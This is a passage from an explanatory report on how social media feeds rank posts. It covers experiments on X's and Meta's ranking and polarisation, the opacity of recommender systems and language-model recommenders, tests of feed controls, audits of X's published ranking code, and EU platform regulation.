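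Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before it began and 3,759 had used the ranked one. Within each group, Gauthier and colleagues compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to stay. They counted everyone by assigned feed, even those who didn't stick to it, though 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

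| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

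Every effect of switching the ranked feed on is statistically significant except the last, and no effect of switching it off is significant. The 95% confidence interval for the overall index runs from 0.04 to 0.21. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

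A small sample alone does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off. The group that switched off was three times as large, and the published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the overall index. A shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions would fall well outside that interval.

A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts 3.1% more common, though liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. In the ranked feed, political activists' posts appeared 27.4% more often, entertainment accounts' posts 21.5% more often, and news outlets' posts 58.1% less often. Wang and colleagues' experiment later that year also found far fewer news links in X's ranked feed.

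Conservative posts made up a larger share of the political posts in ranked feeds, both for Democrats and for other users. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain their results by arguing that ranking changes whom people follow. Suppose X's ranked feed shows Ana a post by a conservative activist, and she follows the account. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will stop getting the ranked feed's recommendations, but she will still see that activist's posts because she follows the account.

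The data fit this explanation. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers also found that a chronological feed would show the people who had moved 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who had stayed, purely because of whom they now followed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed.

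This shows that ranking can have a lasting effect on a feed, but not that the new follows changed people's opinions. Posts selected by the ranking might have changed them instead. The explanation is also unconfirmed for Meta's null result, because Guess and colleagues did not test a switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

Another weakness of comparing the two directions is that people had chosen their initial feeds. X's default is the ranked feed, so anyone on the chronological one had actively chosen it. Those users were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. Random assignment makes each effect reliable for its own group, but it can't show that the groups would have reacted alike to the same change. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the groups on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they could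 not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. An experiment that switched ranking on and then off again for the same people would avoid this problem.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed but changed where hostile political posts appeared in it. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

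The study took place in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who regularly saw political posts on X. After three days with their usual feed, some participants spent a week with a browser extension that pushed hostile posts far down. Others saw extra hostile posts from their own political side. Each group had a separate control group with an unaltered feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

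| Experiment | Participants | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues say each change is similar in size to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small. But the two experiments changed warmth in opposite directions, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants (74.2%) said the extension did not affect their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, and more with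 extra ones, but neither difference was significant in the survey afterwards. The study did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

### Do the results conflict?

The table separates the experiments by platform, period, outcome and the change each one made.

| Experiment | Platform and period | Change to the feed | Effect on policy attitudes | Effect on feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
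| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | None detected | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | None detected | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | Not reported | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |

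The findings on policy attitudes do not contradict each other. The two experiments that switched ranking off agree, and only one experiment switched it on. The experiments also measure slightly different things. Issue polarisation rises when the two sides move apart, while Gauthier and colleagues' index rises when people become more conservative, whichever side they started on. Even if Meta had tested switching ranking on, it might not have found the same result as the experiment on X, because that result depends on what X's ranking promoted in 2023.

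The results on feelings about parties are harder to reconcile. Cunningham's figures for the long-term trend imply that one standard deviation is about 23 degrees, so the effects in Piccardi and colleagues' study are roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Meta's experiment could have detected an effect a third of that size, but it changed hostile content much less. The chronological feed reduced the share of uncivil posts in what people saw on Facebook by about 1.4 percentage points, while Piccardi and colleagues reduced the share of hostile posts by about 9.7 points. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, Meta's switch would have changed them by about 0.3 degrees, or 0.013 standard deviations, which is too small to detect.

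The experiment that added hostile posts suggests the opposite. It raised their share by only about 2.4 percentage points, yet lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees. At that rate, Meta's switch would have changed feelings by 1.4 degrees, or 0.06 standard deviations, which should have been detectable. Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to show which rate is more accurate, and the two studies define hostile content differently. Meta's chronological feed also showed more political and untrustworthy content, which could have offset any benefit from less incivility. Similarly, a small effect could have been masked in the X study, either because X's ranking changed many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, or because Gauthier and colleagues' measure combined feelings about the parties with party loyalty.

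All three experiments changed individual users' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. Milli and colleagues point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Meta's test therefore could not measure how ranking affects what people post. After adjusting for such differences in scale and duration, Cunningham estimates that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 to 20 times what Meta's experiments would measure. An undetected effect of 0.03 standard deviations could then mean a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of 1.1 in American affective polarisation over 40 years.

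Cunningham calls these adjustments rough and has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries adopted the same platforms without a consistent increase.

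## Why is it hard to see what a feed selects for?

Companies keep many details of their ranking secret, but full disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Trained models that nobody wrote by hand determine some of what a feed selects for, and engineers keep changing the rest. Users see their own feeds but not the ones they could have been shown instead, and each method available to outside researchers answers only some questions.

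### Five sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. The most familiar is secrecy. Google, for example, lists the factors it uses to rank news but not their weights. Another is a lack of technical knowledge, since most users couldn't read a platform's code even if the company published it.

Burrell's remaining reason, the way learned models work, applies to experts too. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a model's predictions fit past behaviour, and those numbers don't correspond to reasons a person would give. An engineer could confirm that the model gives Ana a 1.5% chance of replying to the angry post about the mayor's expenses, but might not be able to explain why the figure isn't 0.5%.

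Feeds are also hard to inspect because companies spread the selection objective over labels, weights, filters and launch metrics, and change these settings constantly. X has cut its reply weight since 2023, for example. Companies also run experiments that give different users different versions of a feed on the same day. To explain why Ana saw a post in March, an investigator would need the settings that applied to her then.

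### The data behind a feed

Even with the complete formula, Ana wouldn't know what data the platform had put into it. She supplies some herself, such as her age or, if she allows it, her phone's contact list. The platform records more as she uses the app, including what she follows, clicks and searches for, and how long she stays on each video. From those records it can infer her interests, age group or politics.

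Recorded data can be hard to inspect even on one's own device. Kaplan and colleagues had to disable a protection on the TikTok app's encrypted traffic and work out undocumented data formats to read and reproduce the viewing data the app sends.

Inferences are harder to find because a system can make them unasked. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) tested whether X's system for suggesting accounts had learned people's politics. X has explained in published papers that the system represents each account as a list of 256 numbers and compares the lists to find accounts to suggest. X has not published the lists, so the researchers estimated them.

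From January 2023 to May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded over 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions. The researchers then calculated the lists for 26,509 accounts that best fit those suggestions and the data on who followed whom. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it hadn't, this approximate reconstruction scored the suggested account higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

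Another dataset estimated left-right positions for 8,249 of these accounts from the members of parliament they followed, and calibrated the estimates with political surveys. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the weighted combination of the 256 numbers that best matched those positions and found one with a correlation of 0.887. The best combinations for age and gender had weaker correlations, 0.562 and 0.384, and were largely separate from the political one.

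A search over 256 numbers will always find some match, but with 8,249 accounts, chance alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 (√(256 ÷ 8,249)). More seriously, the reconstruction and the political estimates both use data on whom people follow, which may have raised the observed correlation. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared, and it also learned to place people from left to right, which offers some reassurance.

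Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested what happens without the political information. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the second tracks politics. Ana's list is (0.9, 0.4), account A's is (0.7, 0.5) and account B's is (0.8, −0.3).

with politics: A = 0.63 + 0.20 = 0.83; B = 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60

without politics: A = 0.63; B = 0.72

Account A ranks first only because its politics resemble Ana's. When the researchers removed the political information from their reconstruction, the political diversity of the accounts it suggested rose by 0.48 standard deviations. The topics that suggested accounts posted about barely changed, with a similarity of 0.948 to the original suggestions, where 1 means identical. The researchers did not test this on X itself, whose full system uses more signals. But the study shows why someone could search X's design documents for a political profile and find nothing,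 even though the system had effectively built one. EU privacy law restricts the processing of data that reveals political opinions, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that regulators have yet to settle whether this covers such unintended profiles.

### Preferences inside language models

A company that ranks posts with a language model also gets whatever preferences the model acquired in training. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) measured these preferences using 10,000 X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, politics and other characteristics in a survey. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o Mini repeatedly chose ten out of 100 posts to recommend.

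When the models were given a neutral instruction and only the text of the posts, the share about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among the rest. The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. These preferences affected whose posts they chose. News and social issues made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Averaged over all the instructions, the oldest group's share of the chosen posts was 3.5 points higher than its share of the rest. By the same measure, the share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors, 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors and 4.9 points lower for centrists.

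Adding the demographic details of each post's author to the models' input changed little, so withholding them wouldn't remove the skew. Small changes to the instruction had a larger effect. When Pagan and colleagues asked for "popular" posts, the age skew was 1.7 points against older authors, and when they asked for "controversial" ones it was 11.5 points in their favour. No one could have predicted these figures from the instruction without running the model. The test doesn't show how large the skew would be in a live feed, because the models had no information about the reader.

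### What "why am I seeing this" notices leave out

Platforms offer users short explanations for individual recommendations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) collected TikTok's explanations with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. Every explanation included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many of the specific reasons were wrong. One account that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos.

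An accurate explanation can still leave out most of what a user would need to know. Suppose Ana's app told her that the quarrel about the mayor came first because she had replied to similar posts. Even if that were true, she wouldn't learn how many points a reply earns compared with a like, or that the quarrel had displaced the fire service's notice. Vombatkere and colleagues think their method of linking recommended videos to a person's earlier behaviour could produce more detailed explanations. It could show Ana which of her past likes resembled a new video, although a resemblance doesn't prove that the like caused the recommendation.

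### Do "not interested" buttons work?

Tests of the "Not interested" button disagree so widely that their designs need comparing.

| Test | Platform | Who pressed the button | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | YouTube | Volunteers during normal use | Prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations |
| Liu and colleagues | YouTube | Automated accounts, repeatedly | Removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage |
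| Kaplan and colleagues | TikTok | Automated accounts, repeatedly | 84% fewer videos on the topic than for accounts that kept watching it |

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested YouTube's controls for rejecting videos with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to the site. The extension randomly assigned each person the YouTube control that the button would trigger. Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%, and disliking it prevented 12%.

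*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" was the most effective method on the homepage, but no method had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts pressed the button repeatedly without watching anything in between, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched videos like the ones they rejected. The automated test is therefore better evidence of what the button can do, while Mozilla's study is better evidence of its effect in everyday use.

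Many people never try the button. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know it existed. Pressing it also doesn't always work better than skipping a topic's videos. In the longer TikTok runs, pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of 15 cases, and the other five showed no clear difference.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether prompts help people refine their feeds. For ten days, 15 people used YouTube Shorts with a tool that let them describe what they wanted to see. One version asked for their reactions as they scrolled and adjusted the feed automatically, and the other waited for them to act. People with prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times for the others, some of whom forgot that the tool existed. Videos they wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted group's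 feeds and 20.3% of the other group's. The sample is tiny, and the automatic adjustments account for part of the improvement, but the difference in use suggests that few people will use a control that relies on their initiative.

### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Some newer controls show users part of what a platform has inferred about them. Instagram began testing one called "Your Algorithm" for Reels in October 2025 and has since extended it to its Explore page and main feed, according to Social Media Today. It lists the topics Instagram associates with a user and lets them add topics or ask for less of something. Posts recommended because of a listed topic carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change their preferences, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025).

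This lets people correct a wrong inference, which a "Not interested" button doesn't. But choosing a topic doesn't set the ranking's objective. If Ana asked for more local news, Instagram could meet that request with the fire service's notice or with ten videos of people shouting about the mayor. She can't give accuracy more weight or replies less. She also can't ask for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Other options listed in Meta's *User Control*, such as a Friends tab, give her more say over where posts come from but don't show her how Meta ranks them.

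### What researchers can establish from outside

Researchers can compare many feeds, which a single user cannot. Each of their methods has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Whether a change to the feed altered what people saw, did or thought | Which part of the ranking was responsible, and what would happen if everyone's feed changed |
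| Sock-puppet audit | How recommendations respond to one controlled habit | How real people behave, and how many have similar feeds |
| Data donation | What real users saw | What they would have seen otherwise, and what non-volunteers saw |
| Platform partnership | What happened across many users, with access to internal records | Anything the company withholds, and often the chance for others to repeat the work |

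Bekavac and Mayer (2026) observe that studies of a feed's output can show how it behaves, but not why. Most research is of this kind. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one team had read source code.

The device used can also affect an audit's results. Most TikTok audits have used the website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's volunteers likewise recorded only what X showed them in a browser.

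Partnerships solve some of these problems but leave other researchers dependent on the company for data. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* used a news service's internal logs, which only authorised staff may see. Access is the obstacle for outsiders, since repeating the whole analysis takes about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Huszár and colleagues offered data for their study of politicians on Twitter to researchers who accepted Twitter's terms, which forbade passing it on.

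### How an audit's design can change its conclusion

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies. This took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok had changed its website and the old software no longer worked. One earlier study, more than three and a half years older, had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in the new tests watching a video had the strongest effect.

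In tests by Mosnar and colleagues, follows had a weak effect on what TikTok recommended. This could mean that TikTok gives follows little weight, or that its recommender never received them. When the researchers used EU privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their automated accounts, they found signs that the recommender had not used some of the accounts' likes and follows. Following didn't seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users. TikTok might have changed its ranking over time. The same tests also gave completely different findings when personalisation was measured differently.

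Experiments with real users have the same weakness. A team that had only switched X's ranking off in 2023 would have reported no effect on political opinions, because these changed only when researchers switched the ranking on.

### The loss of CrowdTangle and other tools

Researchers have also lost some of their tools. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to find the public Facebook and Instagram posts that drew the most reactions. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at academic and non-profit institutions, which excludes most newsrooms. Twitter ended free research access to its data interface in 2023.

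CrowdTangle could not show what Facebook's feed selected for, because it counted reactions but not views. A post with many reactions might have had an unusually large audience or an unusually responsive one. The Content Library, which replaced it, gives approved researchers view counts, but journalists lost a quick way to check what was spreading. EU law also lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data, but applying takes too long for anyone following a rumour during an election.

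### The case for secrecy

Platforms argue that spammers would exploit published rules, and the risk is real. Bekavac and Mayer note that much of the commentary on X's 2025 code came from people trying to work out how to increase their reach. Spammers might also fake an audience with the method Kaplan and colleagues used to copy viewing histories between accounts. The researchers sent TikTok forged reports of videos that the new accounts had never watched, and TikTok personalised those accounts' feeds accordingly.

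These are good reasons to hide security measures and spam-detection thresholds, but weaker reasons to hide the objective, because anyone who posts at scale can learn by trial what the feed rewards. Secrecy then puts occasional users and small publishers at a disadvantage. The damage from disclosure also depends on what the platform rewards. If people know that a feed rewards replies, they can pick quarrels to get them. If a publisher knew that a feed rewarded accurate reporting, it would have to report accurately or deceive whoever checked.

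Privacy is a strong argument for protecting individual records. In 2018 Facebook said that an academic's app might have passed data on up to 87 million people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Audits can also intrude on privacy. Only 682 people volunteered for Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, but it analysed the likely politics of thousands who hadn't. Secure access for approved researchers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Disclosing the weights in a value model, by contrast, would reveal nothing about any individual, at least where the same weights apply to everyone.

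Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their trained models, which are expensive to build and which a competitor could copy. The general design is already largely public because the companies' engineers publish papers about it, and a competitor without the same users couldn't reproduce the results from a formula. A dated list of a feed's main objectives and launch metrics would reveal some of a company's strategy to competitors, but it would not expose any user's data and would give spammers little they couldn't discover themselves.

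## What did X's published code reveal?

X has published much more of its ranking software than YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or Facebook, so it is the best available test of whether publishing code makes a feed understandable. Anyone can now read the weights in X's value model and many of the rules that remove or demote posts. But outsiders still can't inspect the trained model that predicts people's reactions, or confirm that X runs the code it published.

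### What each release added and withheld

When Twitter first published its code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Twitter left out its advertising code and anything it thought would endanger users or help bad actors. The release included the weights, but Messing found that it lacked the model's features, trained parameters and data. He saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that Twitter had already changed the weights file once.

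The 2023 code did show that paying for a blue checkmark increased an author's reach. It multiplied a paying author's scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Among accounts a user followed, a paying author's post could therefore outrank a non-paying author's post that had scored almost four times as high before the multiplier. Researchers at New York University were still unimpressed, pointing out in CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* that Musk had also shut down the data interface that academics used to study the platform.

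The second major release, in September 2025, added 65,319 lines of code, including software that uses Grok to label posts. The American Bazaar reported that X left out advertising and safety code, as it had in 2023. This time X also withheld the weights. The code names 30 of them and sets each to zero by default, so running it as published would give every post a score of zero.

In January 2026 X started a new repository for a rebuilt system based on Grok's design. It had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines of code, according to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. PPC Land (2026) found no weights, trained model, training data or advertising code in it, although Musk had promised to include the code that recommends advertisements. He had also promised an update every four weeks, but the next major one came 16 weeks later, on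 15 May.

In the May update, X added a small trained version of its ranking model, Phoenix, which lets outsiders run the code from retrieval to ranking. It also published software for classifying posts and placing advertisements. Before that update, the weights were in a file that X had not released, as helloai pointed out in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Commentary from early 2026 that calls the weights secret was right at the time but is now out of date.

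### The weights and rules published in August 2026

On 13 August X published its weights, more of its filtering rules and the code it uses to train Phoenix. Likes and reposts have the same weights as in 2023, and the weight for replies has fallen to 5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) also lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights apply to predictions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Some readers had reached that figure by dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. X corrected them the next day, explaining that a report is on average over 1,000 times less likely than a like. If it were exactly 1,000 times less likely, the report term would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 that the like term adds. X also says that a report affects ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home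 feed, which should limit organised reporting campaigns. Reports could still affect X's separate safety systems.

The formula includes more than the listed weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60 predictions per post, compared with the 15 in X's May guide. It also describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the reader and the poster follow each other. If Ana and the poster of the angry post about the mayor's expenses followed each other, the post's score for her would be 0.327 instead of 0.102.

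The August code also helps explain "shadowbanning", a loose term for limiting a post's reach without telling its author. X applies 26 more safety checks to a post when the reader doesn't follow its author. Some of the spam checks are deliberately broad and will catch innocent posts. X can therefore drop a post from non-followers' feeds while still showing it to followers, and the author would see the usual reactions from followers but few from anyone else.

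X still withholds the trained model it uses, the prompts for its post classifiers and the advertising auction. It has also replaced several safety thresholds with the placeholder 9.99. Even the published rules can be hard to interpret. Antipov reports that X removes posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds different age limits for different sources of posts.

### Tracing decisions back from the timeline

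The most systematic study of X's code is Bekavac and Mayer's audit of November 2026. It covers the 2025 repository, not the one X started in January 2026. The 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines, so they worked backwards from the finished timeline. For each decision that affects what users see, they looked for the code that makes it, then for the data that code uses, and so on. Each trace ended either inside the repository or at a "dead end", where running code depends on something X has not published.

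At each step, the researchers also checked whether X's 2025 feed could run the code. X had left three older pipelines in the repository, and these refer to 36 settings that it no longer defines, including the 17 weights of the 2023 ranker. Without this check, the researchers could have reported those as hidden settings of the current feed.

They then sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
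|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | The discount for authors the user doesn't follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III: interface only | That the software calls another system, and what it gets back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
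| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which can qualify for extra ways into feeds |

The reputation formula shows the limits of even the most open class. Before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them, it is:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank)

PageRank measures how central an account is in the network of follows. X converts it into a reputation score, rounded and kept between 0 and 100. A PageRank of 0.001 gives a reputation of 94, and 0.000001 gives 58. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but in the 2025 feed reputation is only an input to the ranking model, so the formula doesn't show whether a high reputation helps a post.

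### The 13 dead ends, and which remain

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, most of them in the parts of the system that filter and rank posts. The table groups nine of them by subject and compares them with what X has published since. The audit did not examine the 2026 code, so the last column relies on X's documentation and other people's readings of it.

| Missing from the 2025 repository | What outsiders couldn't determine | Position after August 2026 |
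|---|---|---|
| Two trained ranking models | How a post gets its predicted reactions | Design, training code and a small model published; the live model withheld |
| Values of the 30 weights | Which reactions X rewards | Weights for the new system published |
| On/off switches | Which components run | Many settings published, but experiments can change some of them |
| Grok's prompts and label definitions | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality" | Classification software and many label names published; prompts withheld |
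| Scores for similarity of interests | How shared interests affect ranking | Code for grouping accounts by interest published; live retrieval service withheld |
| Sources of evergreen posts and videos | Who or what selects them | Unclear |

The other four gaps concern the reputation calculation, Grok's topic codes, the assignment of some verification badges and the videos in a carousel within the feed. Someone would have to repeat the audit on the new repository to find out how many of these gaps remain.

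In their audit, Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and they found no filter or score in the release that uses it. However, if X turns on the relevant logging, the software can record how many posts of each leaning it showed each user. Readers can't tell from the repository whether X has turned it on or whether any unpublished system uses the records.

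The 2025 code no longer applied explicit boosts to paying authors, but the ranking model still received each author's verification status. Outsiders could see from the earlier code that a checkmark multiplied a score by 2 or 4, but the 2025 code showed only that it might raise or lower the score by an unknown amount.

### Why shorter code can reveal less

The January 2026 repository was less than 2% as long as the 2025 one, partly because X had left a lot out and partly because it had replaced hand-written rules with a learned transformer. If readers tend to like and reply to paying authors, a model trained on those reactions can learn to favour those authors, even though the code contains no mention of a checkmark.

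In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) made a similar argument about political bias. He argued that preferences once visible in X's code are now inside the trained model. In his view, populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through emotional posts, insults and disinformation. A model that has learned this will promote those accounts without any instruction from Musk.

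Wiedemann is right that a model can acquire a bias nobody wrote down. Readers can't tell from the code whether X's current model favours the right, because that depends on how the model behaves. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, but X has replaced its ranker since then. The article that presents Wiedemann's assessment also says the weights appear to be missing, but X has now published them. His main point still holds, because the same weights can favour different people depending on the model's predictions.

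The training code that X released in August has a similar limit. It shows how Phoenix learns, but the synthetic data X supplied with it contain no record of how real users behave. An outsider who trained a model on these data could test the software but would learn nothing about which posts X's own model ranks highest.

Language models make audits even harder because they can give different answers to the same request. In the 2025 system, Grok labels each post once and X stores the result. Even with Grok's prompts and the model itself, an auditor might be unable to reproduce the label that led to a particular post's removal, and would need the stored copy.

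### What an auditor would need

The debate over X's releases often runs together four questions that require different evidence.

| Question | What X has provided | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| What does the code do? | Much of the ranking and filtering code, with weights | The missing rules and thresholds, and a list of which components are live |
| Is it the code in use? | Its own assurance | Releases dated to match the live versions, the settings for every experiment, and access to the running system |
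| What has the trained model learned? | The model's design, its training code and a small version | The live model or a way to test it, details of its training data, and Grok's prompts, error rates and stored labels |
| What do users end up seeing? | Statistics on labels for some authors | Logs of what X showed and which rules applied, along with records of users' actual feeds |

In July 2026 Musk said that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite outsiders to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews. The August release did not include the entire codebase. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X let some academics see the code beforehand, but reading the code doesn't prove that X runs it. Musk also said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has had only two substantial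 updates since it opened.

An auditor could learn much about the trained model without understanding its internal numbers. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. If switching it on consistently raised the scores by 10%, the auditor would know that the model favours verified authors. The same test could show whether the model favours a political side, though it is harder to change a post's politics without changing anything else about it.

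The published scores don't fully determine what appears on the screen. X can move ordinary posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only beside suitable material. X may also reuse posts it has already scored if someone refreshes the feed within three minutes.

X's main attempt to show people what happens to individual accounts is a tool called Under the Hood, which it began testing with the August release. X said it wanted people to be able to see whether the platform is limiting their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The test began with randomly chosen accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the past month. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticises the tool for providing mostly aggregate statistics in a raw data file. In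 September X added information about posts whose visibility it had reduced because of local laws (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

The tool is only for authors. If the fire service posted its notice on X, it might learn that X had labelled some of its posts as spam, but Ana couldn't use the tool to find out why the notice was so far down her feed. An auditor with logs could check whether X had retrieved the notice, what score it got and which posts displaced it. With logs from many users, the auditor could also check whether a political skew in the feed begins with the choice of candidate posts, the model's predictions or the rules X applies afterwards.

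## What can regulators make platforms disclose or change?

Regulators can make large platforms describe how their ranking works, assess its risks, offer a feed without profiling and share data with researchers. Regulators have so far done much less to change what a feed selects for. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's platform law against the largest companies, first directly challenged engagement-based ranking in November 2026, and that case is still open.

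### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What a platform has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explain its ranking to users, researchers or a regulator | Articles 27 and 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act; China's algorithm register |
| Risk assessment | Work out what harm its feed might do, and reduce it | Articles 34 and 35 of the same Act; the UK's Online Safety Act |
| User choice | Offer another way of ordering the feed | Article 38 of the same Act; China's off switch |
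| Limits on design | Stop using certain signals or features, at least for some users | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places few direct limits on how a feed may rank content, but the European Commission can demand a redesign if a platform fails to reduce a risk. The strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

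A separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts ranking to protect competition. It prohibits the largest companies, called "gatekeepers", from favouring their own services in rankings. As Franck and Peitz point out, it does not regulate the power to recommend as such, so a gatekeeper that could break this law by promoting its own shop would not break it by ranking a quarrel above a safety notice.

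### What a platform has to tell its users

Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing those parameters. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself.

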